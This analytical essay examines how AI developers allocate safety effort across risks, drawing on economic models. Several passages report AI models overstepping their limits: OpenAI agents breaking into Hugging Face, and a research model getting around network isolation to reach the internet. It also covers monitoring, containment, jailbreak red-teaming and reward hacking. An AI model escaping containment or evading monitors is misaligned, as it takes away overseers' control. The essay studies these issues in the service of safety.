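A classifier that checks one message at a time can miss a dangerous project split into innocent-looking pieces, so developers also monitor accounts. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across many requests. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it is testing a system for businesses in which the records stay on the customer's own computers.

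Vetted access is meant to restore capabilities that classifiers block for legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable has the extra restrictions, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first and then to more defenders.

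Access to such a model can help a defender a lot. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 publicly known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the new model had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws. But a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may lack the time or paperwork to apply for access. Anthropic has made access somewhat easier by letting its business customers use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the cyber programme.

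Developers also try to find weaknesses in their safeguards before attackers do. Some offer bug bounties to outsiders who report a working jailbreak, and OpenAI uses both staff and outside testers. In one OpenAI test, automated attackers talk to Astra over several turns and adapt to its answers. Astra passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any attempt. This standard is demanding because even a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has only about a 37% chance of stopping all of a thousand independent attempts. Bounties pay many people to keep trying, which makes such rare failures more likely to be found.

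None of these layers helps much if somebody steals the model. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and restricts who can use them. Anthropic worries about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers and may gain similar abilities without the safeguards. It reports that techniques now in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Because these measures protect developers from competitors as well as the public from misuse, some of the spending on them would make sense even if nobody tried to build a weapon.

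### What manipulation, fraud and AI research get instead

Developers test for manipulation, but the results have much weaker consequences. The Opus 5.5 card reports an evaluation in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with less safety training to see what it could do if it didn't refuse. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

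In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Anthropic considered the model's overall performance on its usage-policy tests broadly comparable to Opus 5's and released it. That may have been reasonable, since the declines could have been small and the summary doesn't give their size. But no threshold required Anthropic to respond to declines it had measured in two areas that critics care about. The special blocking system covers cyber, biology and attempts to copy the model.

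The main restraints on someone who asks Claude for an influence campaign are therefore the model's training, the usage policy and the risk of losing the account. OpenAI seems to treat fraud similarly. It reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when a user asks it to carry out a fraud, but that improvement comes from training and doesn't add a separate layer of protection.

One practical reason for the difference is that instructions for culturing a dangerous virus look unusual, whereas a fraudulent sales email looks much like an honest one. Suppose one email in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. About 99% of the emails it blocked would be honest. This is another reason to monitor accounts for fraud, and it means the lack of a blocking classifier is weak evidence that developers are neglecting fraud.

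For automated AI research, Anthropic has tried limiting the ability itself. While training its November model, it held back gains in skills such as improving the design of language models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. The company says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills, such as coding, did not suffer. Anthropic could have used those gains itself, so holding them back is a fairly credible sign that it is concerned about a risk other than misuse.

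### How the written promises score

Most developers publish less about their work than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so evidence about the wider industry comes mainly from what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by staff at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them.

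Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and set out no process for noticing new ones. One such process is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any danger without working from a list. The team also found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards.

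These results support the critics, with some qualifications. The team scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and it warns that companies may do more or less than they write down. The standard came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the scoring study, so the team was partly judging companies against its own idea of good practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy and nearly everything OpenAI did in the second half of 2026.

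Immature science explains only some of the low scores. A company that adopted the best practices would score 39% for analysing risk but 75% for governance. The team suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. Yet the median company scored only 20% for governance, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, although appointing one doesn't require a new kind of test. Companies evidently also leave out things that are easy to do and check, and measurability can't explain those omissions.

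### What changed after July 2026

OpenAI changed its priorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest frontier training run on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that samples every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools.

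This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required, much more than the 5% that Amodei gave for Anthropic's classifiers, though the two figures come from different companies and cover different kinds of work. OpenAI also runs misalignment monitoring on all outside use of Astra with tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing. By this measure, OpenAI now puts substantial resources into guarding against a risk that has no category of its own in its Preparedness Framework.

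A second escape led OpenAI to pause again. On 20 September a research model in training got around the company's network isolation through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

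In November OpenAI said that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. It now limits models' privileges, runs them in separate virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It continually tests this confinement by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses first. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow model releases and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

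Both new measurements and the incident contributed to these changes. OpenAI dates its strict controls on training and evaluation to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that expert judgement and a few days of new internal tests had led the company to conclude overnight that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company then tightened its controls again.

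Astra's high hacking scores led to formally required protections against loss of control, because the Critical threshold made some of the controls compulsory even inside the company. OpenAI met this requirement partly with alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and with monitoring for misalignment.

Poor measurement also helped cause the July incident. OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A better estimate might have led OpenAI to turn the monitoring on in time.

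Even so, incidents seem to have redirected more effort than tests did. The September halt followed an escape and involved no new threshold. The strictest rule, on internet access, also addresses how the models got out. This is partly good news for critics worried about loss of control, because it shows that a developer will put a great deal of effort into a risk it can't measure well once something has visibly gone wrong. Critics worried about manipulation have less reason for hope, because a slow loss of trust may never produce such an incident.

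## Whether moving effort to less measurable risks would prevent more harm

In 2026 OpenAI moved a lot of effort towards containing its own models. No developer seems to have published the figures needed to tell whether this prevented more harm than spending the same money on biology or manipulation would have. Economists have a simple rule for dividing a budget that shows which facts would answer this question.

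### The last unit of effort

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of effort, E, to divide among n risks. It spends eᵢ on risk i, which prevents an expected harm of Hᵢ(eᵢ). The division that prevents the most harm in total is the one where

H′₁(e₁) = H′₂(e₂) = … = H′ₙ(eₙ) = λ, and e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ = E.

As in the definition of overweighting, H′ᵢ(eᵢ) is the harm that one more unit of effort on risk i would prevent. When effort is divided in the way that prevents the most harm, this value is the same, λ, for every risk that gets any effort. A risk gets none if even its first unit would prevent less harm than λ. Under any other division, the developer can prevent more harm by moving effort to the risk where the next unit would prevent the most.

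The rule assumes that each extra unit of effort on a risk achieves a little less than the one before. That may be wrong for a risk nobody has worked on. If a team working on manipulation risks needs ten people before it achieves anything, adding one person will look like a waste even when adding ten would be an excellent use of money.

It helps to split the value of one more unit into two parts:

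H′ᵢ = Rᵢ × fᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the expected harm that remains after everything people already do about the risk, and fᵢ is the fraction of it that the next unit would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineered pathogens still cause 10,000 expected deaths a year and another researcher would remove 0.01% of them. That prevents one death. If manipulation causes harm equivalent to 500 deaths and another researcher would remove 1% of it, that prevents the equivalent of five. The researcher should work on manipulation, although the danger from pathogens is twenty times as large.

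Most of the evidence about severity concerns R, and there is very little evidence about f. The closest comes from the Delphi study's two scenarios. Its experts expected mitigation to cut the chance of catastrophe by about nine percentage points for both weapons and competitive dynamics, but they were judging efforts by the whole world, not the effect of adding one researcher at one company. The value of f also depends on how much influence a developer has, which may be high over its own model's behaviour and low over what happens on another company's social network.

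### What developers get rewarded for

Even a developer that knew R and f might not follow the rule if other people rewarded it for something else. The standard economic account of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The employer pays

w = αx + β,

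where x is the measured output, α is the bonus for each unit of it, and β is a fixed wage. In the simplest version, the worker cares only about total hours and not about which task fills them. Any bonus at all then draws every hour to the measured task, because an hour spent on the other one earns nothing extra.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher may stop teaching those. The employer can't add a bonus for creative thinking because it has no measure to base one on, so it can only lower the bonus for test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on their assumption that people will do a certain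 amount of work for a flat wage and will divide it as the employer asks.

Several groups reward AI developers for different things. Regulators can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Researchers who score safety frameworks give marks for written commitments. Customers pay for capable models that rarely refuse them, and investors pay for growth. The regulators and scorers need evidence they can inspect, such as a biology benchmark result or a count of blocked jailbreaks. A year spent studying how a chatbot subtly changes people's opinions might produce no such evidence. This probably puts some pressure on developers to focus on risks they can measure, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

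Auditors may face similar pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews research on supposedly external audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope. Such arrangements can favour quick quantitative methods over slower studies of social effects.

The model fits developers poorly in several ways. If it held literally, work on unmeasured risks would disappear, but OpenAI and Anthropic put a lot of work into misalignment. Many people at these companies worry about the dangers and would work on them without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge in a footnote that such unpaid effort can matter a good deal when there are several tasks. In the model, the employer also decides what to measure, whereas developers write many of the criteria they are judged by.

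The result also changes if work on one task makes the other easier. The employer should then pay a larger bonus for the measured task, because the unmeasured one benefits too. Cyber testing seems to help with containment in this way, since people who have watched an AI model break into computers know more about how it might leave a sandbox. It is harder to see how a virology benchmark would help work on manipulation. The economic model is therefore a better argument against concentrating on biology than against concentrating on cyber.

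Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A developer could fund a manipulation team from a fixed budget, judge it by something other than test results, and forbid managers to borrow its staff whenever a biology evaluation is running late. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such restrictions as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to assess.

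### One hundred units

An example with invented figures shows why the balance of effort alone can't settle the dispute. A developer has 100 units to divide among biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control. Each doubling of effort on a risk prevents the same number of further deaths, aᵢ, so

Hᵢ(eᵢ) = aᵢ log₂ eᵢ,

for any effort of at least one unit. One more unit then prevents about 1.44 × aᵢ/eᵢ deaths. To make this equal for all three risks, the developer should divide its effort in proportion to aᵢ.

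Suppose first that measuring a risk makes the work on it more effective. The biology team can see which safeguards fail and drop them, while the other two teams have to guess. Doubling the effort prevents 80 deaths in biology but only 10 in each of the other areas. The best division is 80 units for biology and 10 for each of the others, which prevents 572 deaths, compared with 506 for an equal division.

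Now suppose that measurement makes the work more visible but no more effective. The biology team has impressive results to publish, but doubling the effort on any of the three risks prevents 40 more deaths. The developer would prevent the most deaths, 607, by dividing its effort equally. If it instead gives biology 80 units and the other two risks 10 each, because visible results bring rewards, it prevents 519. One more unit on manipulation would then prevent 5.8 deaths, eight times as many as one more on biology.

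| Units for biology, manipulation and loss of control | Deaths prevented if measuring makes work more effective | Deaths prevented if measuring only makes work visible |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | 572 | 519 |
| 33⅓ each | 506 | 607 |
| 56, 22, 22 | 554 | 589 |

An outsider who knew only that the company spends 80% of its effort on biology couldn't tell whether it was doing the best possible job or wasting much of its budget. They would also need to know whether the measurements improve the work.

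Safety tests probably do improve safeguards in some cases. When OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of their confinement, staff can repair whatever weaknesses the models find. Designers can test a biology classifier to see which dangerous requests get through and which harmless ones it blocks. A virology exam may help a company decide when to switch its safeguards on, but it won't improve them. So money spent on attacking safeguards seems more likely to reduce harm than money spent on yet another set of biology questions.

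A developer that doesn't know which case it is in can still avoid the worst mistakes. The compromise in the last row of the table falls about 18 deaths short of the best result in either case, whereas the 80-unit division could fall 88 short and the equal division 66. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall is called minimax regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to choose a fixed rule for dividing a laboratory's computing power among safety, capability and serving customers, rather than among different risks. The method needs no probabilities, but somebody has to decide which cases to consider, and adding an extreme one can change the answer a lot.

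### What it is worth to find out

The developer could also use some of its effort to learn which case it is in. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. Its best division is then about 55 units for biology and a little under 23 for each of the others, which prevents 571 deaths on average. If it knew which case it was in before dividing its effort, it would prevent 572 deaths in one case and 607 in the other, or 590 on average. Ignoring the effort the study itself took, a study that settled the question would prevent about 18 more deaths on average. The developer could spend up to about 11 of its 100 units on such a study and still prevent more deaths than it would without one. Real studies are less conclusive, so they would justify less effort.

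Information has this kind of value only if it could change a decision. A first serious study of a neglected risk might change a great deal, whereas another written biology test that all the leading models pass would probably change nothing. The Oxford and AI Security Institute persuasion experiments, for example, did not establish whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, a company whose chatbot talks to the same people every day has a much larger problem than a 14-minute experiment can show; if not, OpenAI had a better case for dropping persuasion than its critics allowed.

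Some further research on biology may still be worthwhile. A laboratory trial with current models could show that their safeguards are badly inadequate or more than enough, and it would probably be more useful than a fifth or sixth study of persuasion in short conversations.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give a formal version of the decision to keep investigating. They propose that people write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and have specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. Another round is worthwhile as long as

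c_spec + c_write ≤ ΔL + ΔM + ΔO.

The left side contains the costs of inventing the scenario and estimating its probability and losses. The right side contains the gains from knowing the risk better (ΔL), from protective measures the scenario suggests (ΔM), and from keeping options open (ΔO).

In their model, the exercise helps most in the early rounds. This result supports starting with neglected risks, but it depends partly on the assumption that people who skip the exercise gradually notice the same dangers anyway. If nobody would notice a slow decline in public trust without deliberately looking for it, later rounds could be nearly as valuable as the first.

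### Working without a good test

Until better measurements exist, a developer can choose from several methods to address a poorly measured risk, but none gives a figure as reliable as a cyber test result.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend structured scenarios, a method they borrow from terrorism insurance in the United States. A government programme there asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the hour, the wind, 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. These details let an insurer calculate losses that it could not calculate from a description as general as "a terrorist attack on a city".

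For AI, one group would write the scenario. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost, then multiply the two to get an expected yearly loss. For example, a hypothetical influence campaign with a 2% yearly chance of causing $5 billion in damage would count as $100 million a year. The groups would then publish the result and start again with a new scenario. They should be separate because the writers have good reason to make a scenario frightening, and an underwriter who had no part in writing it can say that it is close to impossible.

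The method has serious weaknesses. Its estimates can't be checked against any actual event. Carpenter and colleagues warn that scenario writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble familiar disasters, and that malicious people, or a misaligned model, could learn from what gets published. Two scenarios may also describe much the same disaster, so adding up their losses would count it twice. For critics of the frameworks, the biggest problem is that the method deliberately considers only sudden losses and leaves out slow changes in risk. It might therefore help estimate the harm from a stolen election or an escaped model, but it would miss the gradual loss of trust that worries people such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

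Probabilistic risk assessment is more systematic. Engineers use it for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where they trace each sequence of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI. Assessors start from a model's abilities, its knowledge and what its users let it do, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from harms to possible causes. They write down their assumptions and evidence, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card covering all the risks they assessed.

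Because AI has so little history of failure, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. These bands reflect the uncertainty but make risks hard to compare. If assessors give one danger a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths if it happens, the expected toll is between 1 and 100 deaths a year. A danger ten times as likely and a tenth as deadly would get the same range. Ziosi and colleagues caution that risk scores can mislead when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources, and a developer deciding whether to move effort to less measurable risks would want them for both purposes.

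The method is also harder to apply to AI than to a power station, where an engineer can divide the plant into pumps, valves and generators and look up how often each one fails. Nobody can divide a language model like this, and it may fail in ways the assessors didn't put in their diagram. The assessment is probably most useful for showing where the experts disagree, because they have to write down their assumptions.

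Incident monitoring relies on past events. Developers can watch how people use their models, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor gather reports from elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues point out that reporting is voluntary and that the collected events may be the most publicized ones rather than the most likely or the worst. They also wrote in February 2026 that the lack of historical data made loss of control hard to estimate. METR's 44 incidents and the Hugging Face break-in have since provided some data, but they don't show how often a minor escape would turn into a disaster.

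Monitoring therefore works better for frequent, reversible harms such as fraud than for dangers whose first clear case could be a catastrophe, or for slow changes that never produce an incident to record.

Developers can also take precautions without a close estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2%. The developer doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 20%, because the safeguard is worth buying either way. OpenAI's rule that frontier models should train without live internet access can be defended in this way, since it blocks many kinds of escape whatever the model's aims are.

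When the answer is less clear, planners can use robust decision making, a method common in climate and disaster planning. They test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that such techniques are still largely untested for frontier AI.

Without a test, a company taking precautions may never learn that a safeguard does nothing, and it has no obvious point at which to stop adding more. Some risks also have no cheap safeguard. Because customers pay for persuasive writing, precautions against manipulation would have to be narrow, such as limits on using one account to run thousands of human-seeming personas, which is how the Chinese dating studio used Claude.

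### Which neglected risks to test next

Good tests would still be better than any of these methods. One informal proposal from within the AI safety field lists four criteria for a good evaluation: researchers can measure the ability rigorously, the results are informative over a wide range of ability and not only near one threshold, the ability is clearly worrying, and a bad result would lead to a useful response.

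By these criteria, sandbox escape is the best candidate for a formal threshold. Anthropic's existing test gives a wide enough range of results to distinguish between models. Since July 2026, few people have needed persuading that the behaviour is worrying. It is also clear that developers should respond by tightening containment and delaying the model's wider use. The threshold would be weakest on rigour, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested.

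Developers could make this worse by training models on the test scenarios. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI models, with the designer as the employer and the model as the worker. A model trained to score well on a few escape scenarios might improve only on those, so testers would need to keep some scenarios out of training.

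Persuasion in conversation does well on the first three criteria, since researchers have already measured it carefully and many people find the idea of a superhuman persuader alarming. It is much less clear how a company should respond to a high score. The company could restrict automated messaging, require campaigns to identify themselves, or watch political uses more closely. It should probably choose the response before paying for more experiments, since otherwise it may end up with an accurate measurement it has no use for.

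Help with surveillance is a less obvious candidate, and it would cover part of the risk of concentrated power, which frameworks mostly leave out. Testers could ask a model to build a system for tracking phones, then tell it to remove the check for a warrant, as the consultant in Mali did. They could record whether the model complied and how many hours of skilled work it saved. Developers might respond by training the model to refuse or by vetting government contractors more carefully. The test wouldn't measure how many people a government would persecute, just as a virology exam doesn't measure how many people would make a weapon.

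A gradual loss of public trust fails the first criterion, because no test of a single model before release could isolate that model's contribution. Surveying the same people repeatedly for years, including some heavy chatbot users, would be more informative, but a developer would get the results long after releasing the model.
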